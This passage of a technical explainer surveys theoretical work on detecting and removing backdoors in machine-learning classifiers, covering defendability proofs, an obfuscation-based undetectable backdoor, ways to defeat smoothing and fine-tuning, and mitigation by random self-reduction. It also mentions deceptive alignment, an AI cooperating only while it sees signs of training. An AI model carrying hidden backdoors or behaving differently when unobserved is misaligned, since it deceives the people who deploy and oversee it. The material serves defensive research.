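Suppose the attacker could see the trigger x\* before choosing f. It could use the indicator of x\* as the original function and the indicator of another random input as the backdoored one. These functions differ on only two inputs in a million, one of which is the trigger. In both the honest and backdoored cases, the defender receives the indicator of a random input together with an unrelated random input. (A small adjustment handles the rare case in which the two inputs coincide.) No defender can then do better than guess at random,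 however much it computes. The original function has the unusual value at the trigger, and the backdoor removes it. An attacker who could choose the trigger could do the same by drawing x\* at random before picking f.

In the actual game, the attacker must choose the indicator of some input a before the trigger x\* is drawn at random. The trigger is almost never a, so f returns 0 on it and f\* must return 1. The only function in the class that does so is the indicator of x\*. The defender can flag any input on which the function returns 1, and will be wrong about once in a million games.

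The same class shows how much seeing the input can help a defender. If the attacker picks a at random, then f and f\* are each the indicator of a uniformly random input, so a detector that receives only the function has an advantage of exactly zero, even with unlimited computing power. A defender that also has the input is almost always right.

The game also covers only triggers drawn at random from D. In the constructions from earlier sections, the key holder alters an ordinary application by adding a signature or a secret vector. The altered application is not a random draw from D and may have almost no probability under D, so a guarantee for random triggers does not extend to it. The same is true of triggers for the statistically hidden backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, so their negative result and the positive one below differ partly because they concern different kinds of trigger.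 When a model goes wrong without anyone having planted a backdoor, the trigger is not drawn at random either.

### VC dimension and the main theorem

How well the defender can do depends on how varied the functions in the class are. The standard measure of this variety is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to the inputs in it, some function in the class gives exactly those answers.

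Rules that approve every income above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single income, because the cut-off can lie on either side of it, but they do not shatter two, because no such rule approves the lower income and refuses the higher one. Rules that divide the points of a plane by a straight line have VC dimension 3. The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two inputs. An attacker who sees the trigger first can therefore defeat every defender even in a very simple class.

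With the steps in the right order, Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues gives the highest confidence that any defender can guarantee for a class of VC dimension d:

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Θ omits constant factors, which the full proof gives. No method can guarantee the defender a confidence above max(½, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and one method achieves max(½, 1 − 15dε). The defender's confidence therefore approaches certainty if and only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

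### How the attacker uses a shattered set

The proof of the upper limit uses an attacker who takes d inputs that the class shatters and sets one of them, s, aside. The distribution D assigns probability ε to each of the other d − 1 inputs and the remaining probability to s. The attacker chooses the value of f on each of those d − 1 inputs by tossing a coin, and fixes its value on s at 0.

If the trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs, the attacker reverses the answer there and leaves the others unchanged. Shattering guarantees that the class contains a function with these answers. The change affects inputs with a total probability of ε, which the rules allow. The defender can only guess whether the answer was reversed, because a reversed coin toss has the same distribution as the original, and the answers on the other inputs came from separate tosses.

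If the trigger is s, the attacker has no permitted move, so the defender can safely accept s whenever it appears. The defender has to guess only on the other inputs, which come up with probability (d − 1)ε, and it guesses wrong half the time. For d = 100 and ε = 1 per cent, no defender can be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

This attack relies on a contrived distribution, as worst-case proofs often do. For a particular class and realistic data, the defender may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

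### Relearning the honest answer

The defender trains a replacement for the function it received. It labels random inputs with that function, learns a new function from these examples alone, and flags the suspicious input if the two functions disagree on it. If the received function is f\* but the sample contains no input on which f\* differs from f, the examples are exactly what f would have produced, so the new function is learned without any information about the trigger.

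The proof uses a learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. It uses m − 1 labelled random inputs to predict the label of one more, with an error rate of at most d/m. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which lists every combination of answers that functions in the class can give on all m inputs and connects any two combinations that differ on just one input. The known labels leave either a single combination, which settles the prediction, or two connected ones. For each connected pair, the method fixes in advance which combination it will predict.

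Which of the m inputs is unlabelled determines which of the true combination's connections decides the prediction. The method errs only if the arrow on that connection points away from the true combination. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always choose the arrows so that at most d of them point away from any combination. Because all m inputs are random draws, each is equally likely to be the unlabelled one, so the chance of an error is at most d/m. For the indicator functions, all the arrows can point to the all-zeros combination, which means predicting 0 for every new input.

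A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f\* and f differ, perhaps the trigger itself. The chance of including such an input is at most (m − 1)ε, so setting m to about 1/(5ε) keeps it below one fifth. The defender then repeats the procedure on r independent samples and takes a majority vote.

The vote can go wrong on a trigger only if at least half of the predictions are wrong. Then either at least a quarter of them came from contaminated samples, or at least a quarter were wrong just because learning is imperfect. Each sample is contaminated independently with probability at most one fifth, so the chance that at least a quarter are contaminated is at most exp(−r/200), where r is the number of votes. The defender can make this chance as small as they like by adding votes.

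Taking more votes does not remove the ordinary errors, because all the votes concern the same input and some inputs are hard to predict from almost any sample. But if an average of d/m of the predictions are wrong, then a quarter or more of them are wrong in at most 4d/m of all games. By the same reasoning, the majority is wrong on an honest pair with probability at most 2d/m. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall error is about 3d/m, or less than 15dε.

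The voting idea comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, an adversary may replace a fraction η of the training examples and knows which input the learner will have to classify. The learner splits n examples into about 7ηn groups, trains a classifier on each group and takes a vote among the classifiers. The adversary can replace only ηn examples, so they can corrupt at most about a seventh of the groups. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is proportional to d × η. Christiano and colleagues had to adapt the proof because their attacker changes the function rather than the data. The defender's samples contain wrong labels only when a random draw lands on an input where the original and changed functions differ.

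### A worked example

For a class of VC dimension 100 and a backdoor that changes at most one answer in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and a single prediction is wrong with probability at most 100/200,000, or 0.05 per cent. With 2,000 votes, the probability that a quarter of the samples are contaminated is below 0.005 per cent. The majority wrongly flags an honest input at most 0.1 per cent of the time and misses a trigger about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the overall error is near 0.15 per cent. The shattered-set attack shows that no method can guarantee an error below about 0.005 per cent for such a class.

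The defender labels 400 million inputs in total. If the attacker uses its full allowance, about 400 of these labels are wrong, and the defender cannot tell which. Because the inputs are split into 2,000 separate samples, only roughly 360 samples contain wrong labels, too few to change the result of the vote.

Without voting, the defender would need a much smaller sample to avoid contamination. The best compromise is a single sample of about 14,000 inputs. The same reasoning then gives an error bound of 1.4 per cent, more than nine times the bound with voting.

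These figures assume that half of all rounds involve a trigger. At a real bank, triggers would be far rarer. If one application in a million is a trigger, a defender with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag up to 1,000 honest applications for every trigger it catches. That may be acceptable if employees can review the flagged applications by hand, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

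The learning method's error rate is also only an average over samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that, for most classes of practical interest, some versions of the method have a low average error but occasionally a very high one. In this example, up to a constant factor, one sample in a hundred could yield a function that errs on 5 per cent of inputs. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the game is scored only on the average rate of success. But if a bank relearned its classifier once and used the result to check every application, one bad sample could raise the error rate for all of them.

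### Averaging over nearby functions

Learning from scratch is not the only way to recover the honest answer. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues analyse a defence that keeps the function it received, f′, and looks at other functions close to it. The distance |h − f′| is the share of inputs from D on which h and f′ disagree. The defender draws one function h at random from the class, with probability proportional to

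P(h) × exp(−m|h − f′|),

and flags the input if h and f′ disagree on it. Here P is a starting distribution over the class. This formula is known from physics as a Boltzmann distribution, and the number m controls how closely h keeps to f′.

The defence works because the distances from f and f\* to any function h differ by at most ε. Replacing f with f\* therefore multiplies the probability of drawing h by at most exp(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. This means a defender that holds f\* is at most 7.4 times as likely to draw a function that gets the trigger wrong as a defender that holds f. For a defender that holds f, the trigger is like any other random input, because the attacker fixed f before the trigger was drawn at random. The chance that h is wrong on the trigger is therefore the average distance between h and f.

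For a suitable P, the error is at most a constant times dε × log(1/(dε)). The logarithm is about 9 in the worked example, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than the one from voting. Christiano and colleagues prove that no refinement of this argument can remove the logarithm.

The paper nevertheless presents this approach as more promising for real models. It needs only one draw, while the other defence needs many rounds of training, and a defender could approximate the draw by adding random noise to the trained weights. The defender can also measure how far the function being tested is from its typical neighbours. If that distance is small, the defence is reliable for this function, whatever the VC dimension of its class. The paper does not test these theoretical arguments on trained networks.

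### From small classes to neural networks

A VC dimension of 100 is tiny for a neural network. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), the VC dimension of ReLU and similar networks with W weights in L layers grows roughly like W × L × log W. For a million weights in ten layers, this is on the order of 10⁸. The theorem would then guarantee a useful defence only against backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a hundred million.

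An attacker who wants to change the answer to a single application could easily stay below that limit, and the defender could then, in principle, detect the attack. But the defender would need many samples, each containing well over a hundred million inputs. The true requirement may be much lower, because networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. Kaneko calls sample bounds of this type loose at the scale of current language models.

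Computing time is a more serious obstacle. The learning method in the proof searches the possible ways of directing the arrows, which can take exponential time. Even with the worked example's VC dimension of 100, a class may allow up to about 10³⁷² combinations of answers on 200,000 inputs, far too many to list. Theorem 4.1 therefore shows that the function and the input together contain enough information to expose a random trigger, but whether a defender can extract it in polynomial time depends on further properties of the class.

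## For which kinds of function can the defender judge inputs efficiently?

Christiano and colleagues also analyse the game with a polynomial-time defender. They call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), the defender can win with probability at least 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. The condition on ε limits the attacker to rare changes. Without it, only trivial classes would qualify, because the VC bound applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power.

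Every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently is efficiently defendable, and so are some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

### Learning supplies a defence

The standard definition of learnability is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a single algorithm works for every function f in the class and every distribution D over inputs. The algorithm receives an error limit α, a failure probability β, and random inputs from D with the value of f on each. In time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β, it must produce a fast program h that, with probability at least 1 − β, disagrees with f on at most a fraction α of inputs drawn from D.

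One example is a class of loan rules based on 50 yes/no questions, where each rule approves an application if the answers to its required questions are all "yes". The learner starts by assuming all 50 questions are required. Whenever it sees an approved application, it crosses off the questions the applicant answered with "no". It never crosses off a question the rule requires, so it can only err by refusing someone the rule would approve. A standard calculation shows that (50/α) × ln(50/β) examples are enough.

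Corollary 5.2 of Christiano and colleagues replaces the slow prediction method in the relearning defence with a PAC learner and keeps the voting. To win 99 per cent of games (δ = 0.01), the defender sets both α and β to δ/12, or 1/1200. A single prediction is then wrong with probability at most δ/6, and after the vote these ordinary errors add at most δ/2 to the chance of losing. About 920 votes keep the risk from contaminated samples below δ/2 as well.

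For the loan rules, each vote uses a sample of about 660,000 examples. The guarantee requires that at most a fifth of these samples contain an answer the backdoor changed, so it covers backdoors that change up to three answers in ten million. The defender labels about 600 million applications in total, which is a modest amount of computation.

A defender that holds the whole function can also choose which inputs to run it on. Learning theorists call these runs membership queries, and they can make learning much easier. A parity function, for example, is true when an odd number of certain secret questions have the answer "yes". When some of the labels are wrong, cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from random examples, but an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin learns them easily with queries. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out this contrast in 2024. They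 also noted that the advantage depends on the distribution, and that a method that has to work for every distribution doesn't gain it from queries.

Queries are risky in the backdoor game because the attacker knows the defender's method and could change the function at inputs the defender is sure to query. The defence still works if each query, taken on its own, has distribution D, because the chance that a given query lands on an input where the function was changed is then at most ε, as before.

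### Some unlearnable classes are easy to defend

Efficient defendability does not imply efficient learnability. Christiano and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, in which every program can look up entries in the same public table of random bits. Their example is a class with one function for each n-bit key K. On input x, the function returns the table's entry for the pair (K, x).

With n = 20, there are about a million functions and a million inputs. Two of these functions typically disagree on 524,000 inputs, give or take a few thousand. An attacker who has chosen one function needs a second that agrees with it almost everywhere, and will not find one in the class. The defender can therefore accept every input without examining it, because under the rules the defender wins when the backdoored function is invalid.

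The attacker can't get around this by concentrating D on a handful of inputs. On any small set of inputs, some pairs of functions agree on all but one, but a permitted change can affect only inputs whose total probability is at most ε. These inputs therefore have to be rare, which means there must be many of them. Once there are many more than n, even 2ⁿ functions are too few for two of them to agree on nearly all the inputs.

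A learner, by contrast, has to reproduce the function. It could do so by finding K, but a wrong key gives no hint about the right one, so it would have to try a large share of the 2ⁿ keys. If it doesn't find K, it has to write a program that predicts 2ⁿ coin tosses without consulting the table, and any program it can write in polynomial time is far too short for this. The paper's proof covers only this second case explicitly.

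The example is contrived in two ways. The defender wins only because the attacker has no legal move, and the functions depend on a table that quickly becomes too large to store as n grows. The table takes up 137 gigabytes at n = 20 and quadruples with each additional input bit.

Christiano and colleagues repair the first defect by enlarging the class. Each function now also has one special input, written openly in its description, at which it returns a stored answer. The attacker can therefore always insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is the special one. They conjecture that the second defect could be repaired, if one-way functions exist, by replacing the table with a pseudorandom function, which produces random-looking answers from a short key. However, two keys might produce nearly the same function, and the attacker would then be allowed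 to use one as the backdoored version of the other.

### A decision tree reveals rare paths

Decision trees are a more natural class. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions, where each answer determines the next question or leads to a leaf that holds the decision. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely, so the answers to different questions are independent, and yes and no are equally likely. A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs therefore reaches a given leaf after k different questions. Their defence (Theorem 6.1) counts the questions on the suspicious input's path and flags the input if there are too many.

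Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of the answers, about one in a trillion. The defender flags every input whose path has 20 or more questions. Each leaf at that depth receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

The defender rarely misses a trigger. Suppose the trigger's path has *a* questions in the original tree and *b* questions in the backdoored one. Any input that gives the same answers to these questions, at most *a* + *b* in all, reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up a share of at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. The attacker may change at most a share 2⁻⁴⁰, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. If the trigger escapes the check because *b* is 19 or less, then *a* is at least 21. But the trigger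 was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed the original tree, so the probability that its path there is that long is at most 1,000/2²¹, or about 0.05 per cent.

For trees with s leaves and an allowed error δ, the threshold is log₂(s/δ) questions, and ε must be below δ²/s². The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples. Algorithms that also use membership queries can learn them, so these trees were already known to be defendable. However, learning requires evaluating the tree many times.

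The depth check is faster but tolerates fewer changes. Counting all the trees with 1,000 leaves and 100 possible questions shows that their VC dimension is below 10,000. The VC bound then implies that a defender with unlimited computing power could keep its error at 0.1 per cent even if the attacker changed six answers in a billion. That is thousands of times as many as the depth check allows.

The proof also assumes that the answers are independent of one another. On a real loan form, homeowners are more likely to have a mortgage, and such correlations can send many ordinary applicants down a long path, where the depth check would flag them all. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods exist for other distributions and for other functions that are constant on large regions, but they have not proved it.

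### Hiding one changed answer in a circuit

Polynomial-size circuits can compute anything that a polynomial-time program can. Valiant showed that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, even with membership queries. The random-table example shows that unlearnability alone does not rule out a defence, but Theorem 5.5 of Christiano and colleagues rules one out under the additional assumption of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

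The proof uses a pseudorandom function C_K, which takes an n-bit input and returns one bit. Without the key K, no efficient algorithm can tell its answers from coin tosses. The function must also be puncturable, meaning that the owner of K can make a punctured key that computes C_K everywhere except at one chosen input x\*. The value C_K(x\*) still looks like a coin toss to someone who has only the punctured key.

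One can build such a function from a generator that stretches a seed into two new seeds, left and right. K is the first seed. Each bit of the input selects the left or right seed for the next step, and the final seed gives the answer. To puncture the key at 101, the owner shares the seeds for 0, 11 and 100, the three branches that leave the path to 101. These seeds yield the answers for the other seven three-bit inputs. They do not help with 101, because one half of a generator's output reveals nothing useful about the other half. For 128-bit inputs and seeds, the punctured key takes up two kilobytes.

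The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. It makes all n-bit inputs equally likely, draws a random key K, and uses an obfuscated circuit for C_K as the original function f.
2. After chance has drawn the trigger x\*, the attacker punctures K at x\*. It writes a circuit that uses the punctured key on every other input and returns a stored bit on x\*. The stored bit is the opposite of C_K(x\*).
3. It obfuscates this circuit to obtain f\*.

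The two functions differ on one of 2ⁿ inputs, so ε = 2⁻ⁿ. For large n, this is below any limit of the form 1/p(n, 1/δ). The proof uses intermediate pairs to connect the two pairs that the defender has to tell apart, (f, x) and (f\*, x\*).

- The pair (f, x) has exactly the same distribution as (f, x\*), because the attacker fixed f before chance drew x\*.
- Now replace f with a function f̃, which is built like f\* but stores the correct bit C_K(x\*). The circuits behind f and f̃ give the same answer on every input. If they also have the same size, which idle gates can ensure, then iO guarantees that no efficient defender can tell the obfuscated versions apart.
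- Finally, replace f̃ with f\*. Only the stored bit changes. Suppose an efficient defender could notice this. Someone with the punctured key, x\* and a bit that is either C_K(x\*) or a coin toss could store that bit in the circuit, obfuscate it and run the defender. This would distinguish the true bit from a coin toss with half the defender's advantage, which contradicts puncturability.

The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guess.

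The attacker could skip puncturing the key and obfuscate a circuit that computes C_K and reverses the answer at x\*. This circuit computes the same function as the one in step 2, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. The proof uses the punctured key because a circuit containing all of K would determine the missing bit.

Obfuscation is essential because in a readable circuit the defender would see the comparison with x\* and could flag that input, as it does in the class whose special inputs are stated openly.

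### With more computing power, or with the key

For the same class and attacker, a defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins. For example, a circuit with 128 input bits and at most a million gates can be described in fifty million bits, so the class of such circuits has VC dimension at most fifty million. The attacker changes the circuit's output on only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so by the VC bound the best defender's error is below 10⁻²⁹.

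Against this particular attacker, the defender could try every key. If it collects the function's answers on 300 random inputs, they will almost certainly match only K or a key that gives practically the same answers. The defender then computes C_K on the suspicious input and compares the result with the received function's answer. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys is infeasible in practice, which is why the limit on computing time matters so much here.

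A defender that is given K can win in polynomial time, without any search, by evaluating C_K once. Christiano and colleagues point this out because the people who train a model usually know more about its origin than the game allows the defender to know.

### The attacker also picks the honest function

Theorem 5.5 is a worst-case result, showing that no efficient method can protect every polynomial-size circuit. The original function in its proof is already an obfuscated pseudorandom function. In the bank example, the honest classifier would approve or refuse applications seemingly at random. No bank would want such a classifier, and ordinary training would not produce it. Kaneko makes the related objection that the attacker obtains this backdoor by choosing the function directly, which someone who only poisons training data cannot do.

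A more useful classifier could use the same construction for only some of its inputs. Suppose a simple, learnable rule decides 90 per cent of applications and an obfuscated pseudorandom function decides the other 10 per cent. When the suspicious application is among that 10 per cent, the proof of Theorem 5.5 still applies and the defender can only guess, so the defender can win at most about 95 per cent of games. The theorem does not cover the remaining applications, and a defender that relearns the simple rule would catch triggers among them.

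So the theorem leaves open how well an efficient defender can protect a typical trained network. Christiano and colleagues take a step towards that question in an appendix, where chance draws the original function from a fixed distribution P′ and the attacker no longer chooses it. The defender uses the averaging method described earlier, which compares the function it received with a randomly drawn neighbour h. Corollary A.8 carries over the earlier error bound, with the distance between f and h now averaged over P′ as well. (The paper prints the bound's other factor as exp(mε), but the lemma behind it gives exp(2mε).)

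If the defender knows P′ and starts from it, the average distance is at most the average number of bits needed to record a function's answers on m random inputs, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by m. This bound is smaller when the functions are more predictable. For example, let ε be one in a million and m a million. If 2,000 bits are enough to record a typical function's answers on those inputs, the error is at most about 1 per cent, whatever the class's VC dimension. This bound suits trained networks better than the worst-case bound, because their answers may be far more regular than those of an arbitrary network of the same size.

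However, Corollary A.8 does not limit the running time. In Theorem 5.5, the attacker also draws its function from a fixed distribution, by picking K at random. A 128-bit key determines all the answers of such a function, so the formula gives an error below 0.1 per cent. Yet the theorem implies that no efficient algorithm can carry out the draw the defender needs, even approximately. Replacing the worst case with an average therefore helps an efficient defender only if the distribution consists mostly of functions whose neighbours the defender can sample.

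### Sampling around trained networks

Experiments suggest that sampling networks with weights close to a trained network's can work well against ordinary backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly make small random changes to a network's weights while keeping its performance on a few trusted inputs high. For each set of weights, they record the loss (a measure of error) on the trusted inputs and on the suspicious input, treating the original network's answer to the suspicious input as correct. If the network handles the suspicious input in the usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted inputs, so a weak correlation is a sign of a trigger.

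Keenan and colleagues' method relies on the idea that a backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so the backdoor tends to depend on combinations of weights that normal behaviour hardly uses. A random change to those combinations then affects triggers and ordinary inputs differently. Both this method and the averaging defence examine functions close to the suspect one. The averaging defence checks whether those functions give a different answer, while Keenan and colleagues look at which inputs react to the same changes.

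The experiments on image classifiers covered seven attacks on four datasets and scored each defence on how well it stopped the attack without reducing accuracy. The proposed method averaged 0.93 out of 1, and the next best averaged 0.83. On language models, the method ranked a randomly chosen trigger as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input at least 98 per cent of the time, for each type of backdoor. This held even when a model's makers had trained the backdoor to produce normal-looking internal activations. That training defeated methods that inspect those activations.

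These results do not conflict with Theorem 5.5. The researchers call the disguised models "obfuscated", but the disguise comes from training and has no cryptographic guarantee. The triggers also came from known kinds of attack, whereas the attacker in the game knows the defender's method and can adapt to it. The experiments are evidence about networks that training produces, which the theorem does not address. They do not guarantee that the method works on a network built to evade it.

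### Simple structural checks can fail

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how a function computes its answer, as the depth check does for decision trees. An obvious extension to Boolean formulas, which combine yes/no inputs with AND, OR and NOT gates, is to check each gate separately. The defender would flag an input if it gives any gate a rare combination of values.

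Thomas Read found a backdoor that passes this check. The original formula returns 1 exactly when the last two input bits, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. The backdoored formula also returns 1 when the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which changes the answer on a single input, 11…10. Written plainly, the backdoored formula would contain the AND of the first n − 1 bits, which equals 1 on only two of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the check would detect it.

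Read spreads this AND over a chain of steps. The chain starts with t₁ = x₁ and continues with

tₖ = (tₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ,

up to k = n − 1, where tₙ₋₁ is the formula's answer. If xₙ is 1, each step simply returns xₖ and forgets the earlier inputs. If xₙ is 0, a step returns 1 only when every input so far has been 1. The inputs with xₙ = 1 keep the gates busy, and as a result every gate receives every possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. With n = 40 the backdoor responds to one input in a trillion, yet none of its gates does anything unusual on that input.

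Looking at all gates at once doesn't solve the defender's problem, because in a long formula almost every input produces a rare pattern across the gates. Relearning would easily catch this backdoor, since the original formula is just an AND of two inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a structural defence might first rewrite the formula into a form that exposes the rare part. They do not say how to find such a form in general, and an attacker would choose a formula for which it is hard to find.

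Paul Christiano and his co-authors have another reason to prefer structural defences. They study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns by itself to cooperate only while it sees signs that it is in training. If ordinary learning caused the fault, relearning the function could reproduce it. A defence that recognises the mechanism would not have this weakness, but the paper's only substantial example is for decision trees. Progress on large networks has been limited. Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, nobody can yet tell from its activations that something has gone wrong.

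### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. This class lies between decision trees and general circuits. The longest chain of gates from input to output in these circuits grows only like the logarithm of n, and they compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. No answer appears to have been published by December 2026.

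Relearning is unlikely to provide a defence. Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can PAC learn these formulas if a certain problem related to the RSA cipher is hard. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) extended such results to learners that can also choose their own queries, assuming that one of three problems is hard, among them inverting RSA and factoring certain products of two primes.

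The argument treats decryption as the function to learn. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt random bits and so produce any number of labelled examples. A membership query means asking the owner of the secret key to decrypt a chosen ciphertext. A learner that could then predict the decryption of a new ciphertext would break the cipher, and some ciphers are designed to withstand this attack. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can carry out the decryption, so no efficient learner can handle all such formulas.

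This does not show that the class is indefensible, because the defender has the formula itself, with the decryption key somewhere inside it. A defence would have to use that structure. One could try to prove that no defence exists by repeating the argument of Theorem 5.5, but both f and f\* must belong to the class. The attacker would therefore need a puncturable pseudorandom function of logarithmic depth and an obfuscator whose output also has logarithmic depth. Ordinary iO guarantees only that the obfuscated circuit has polynomial size.

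## Can a backdoor be made harmless without being found?

The undetectability theorems do not prevent a bank from removing a backdoor. The bank can discard the delivered classifier and train its own, without learning whether the original had a backdoor. This takes as much work as the job the bank wanted to outsource, so researchers have looked for procedures that take less work and still use the suspect model.

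### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such procedure, called smoothing, in 2022. Instead of running the model h on an input x, the bank adds random noise e to x several times, runs h on each noisy copy and averages the outputs:

h_σ(x) = average of h(x + e).

In the usual version, e is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If two inputs are much closer together than σ, the distributions of their noisy copies almost coincide, so h has nearly the same average output on both. For example, if x′ is a tenth of σ away from x, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.04. If h's outputs lie between −1 and +1, the two averages therefore differ by at most 0.08. This bound holds for every h, however the planter designed it.

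h_σ must also stay accurate, since a model that gives everyone the same answer is robust in this sense too. This requires noisy copies to resemble ordinary inputs, because h may be accurate only on those. It also requires the true function to change slowly, so that the right answer for a noisy copy is nearly right for x. More noise gives more protection but also more error. The bank can measure this error on held-back data instead of assuming that these conditions hold.

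For yes/no classifiers, the bank can take a majority vote among the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann state a guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019: if a share p of the copies votes for the winning answer, no change to x shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, this safe distance is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

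Smoothing fails when the planter's change is too large for the noise to mask, as with the random-feature backdoor. Adding the key s reverses the answer on nearly every input, including the noisy copies, so h(x + e + s) = −h(x + e) for almost every e. The averages at x and x + s are therefore opposite at every noise level. In the earlier example, the key has length 20 and a typical coordinate has size 1. Noise well above 20 would bring the two averages together only by pushing both towards zero, which would leave the bank without a usable answer.

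Smoothing works better against a plain signature check, because noise spoils the signature. But a planter who knows the noise level σ can protect the signature with an error-correcting code. The 2022 paper therefore recommends smoothing only with caution, when the bank has a reliable limit on how much a planter can change an input unnoticed.

A planter can also defeat smoothing without changing any input. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a planter who wants to favour a particular customer can corrupt the model's answers on the whole neighbourhood of that customer's application. The model then gives the planter's answer on nearly all the noisy copies, so the calculated safe distance is large. Real applications can fall in that neighbourhood so rarely that the model's measured accuracy does not change.

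### Further training

The bank might instead try to disrupt the backdoor by running a few steps of gradient descent on its own data, which takes much less computation than full training. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can make this useless. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with one weight, and gradient descent moves that weight in proportion to the entry, so no weight moves if every entry is zero.

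Their Theorem 5.7 achieves this for any network N whose output is a yes/no decision. The planter places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit compares the sum of the three votes, each 0 or 1, with 1.5. Since the copies agree, the sum is 0 or 3, so a slight change to the unit's own weights does not change the output either. Because no small change to a single weight affects the output, the gradient is zero for every loss computed from the outputs. The new network computes the same function as N, is about three times as large, and keeps any backdoor that N had through any number of training steps.

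This rules out a general guarantee that further training removes backdoors from a network from an untrusted source. It is weak evidence about ordinary networks, whose gradients are not zero. The construction is also easy to notice, because a bank that trains the network on examples it gets wrong will find that no weights have changed, and inspecting the weights will reveal three identical copies. The bank could then keep one copy and train it. It could also add random noise to all the weights at once, since the majority vote protects only against changes to one copy at a time. The theorem therefore matters mainly for customers who fine-tune a model without examining it.

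### Asking random questions instead

The defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that are right on most inputs but not all. The user replaces the question they want answered with several random questions and works out the answer from the model's replies. The defence therefore does not rely on the model's behaviour near the suspicious input.

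Alam and Saalmann explain the idea with polynomials. Suppose the true function f is a polynomial of degree 2 in many variables, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. To find f(x\*), the bank draws a random direction b and queries the model at x\* + b, x\* + 2b and x\* + 3b. Along this line f is a quadratic p(t) in a single variable, and every quadratic satisfies

p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

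The left side is f(x\*), and the right side can be computed from the three replies alone. Each query point, taken on its own, is uniformly random whatever x\* is. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three replies are right with probability at least 2/3. The bank repeats this with new directions and takes the most common result. A planter may choose x\* and corrupt the model's outputs on every input near it, but can't influence which points the bank queries.

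Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a definition of security. A procedure they call a mitigator receives the suspect model and, if it needs them, fresh labelled examples. Its output must have practically the same distribution for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. This distribution may depend on the data but not on the model, so the planter cannot noticeably affect the output while keeping the model accurate enough. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than learning from scratch, because otherwise the bank could ignore the delivered model and train its own. The mitigator only queries the model, so it works equally well against backdoors that are white-box undetectable, and the proofs that it works need no cryptographic assumption.

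The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check on labelled examples, and the true answers to have a suitable structure, which the bank generally has to assume. This assumption is unavoidable in some form. If the true function assigns each answer by coin toss, each reply from the model reveals one answer and gives no information about the others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in that case, a learner can replace the queries with a proportional number of random examples and do just as well.

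### Rebuilding a model from a list of parities

A global mitigator produces a complete clean model. The one in the 2024 paper handles functions of n yes/no answers, coded as +1 and −1, where all combinations of answers are equally likely. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the answers. For example, the majority of three answers is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

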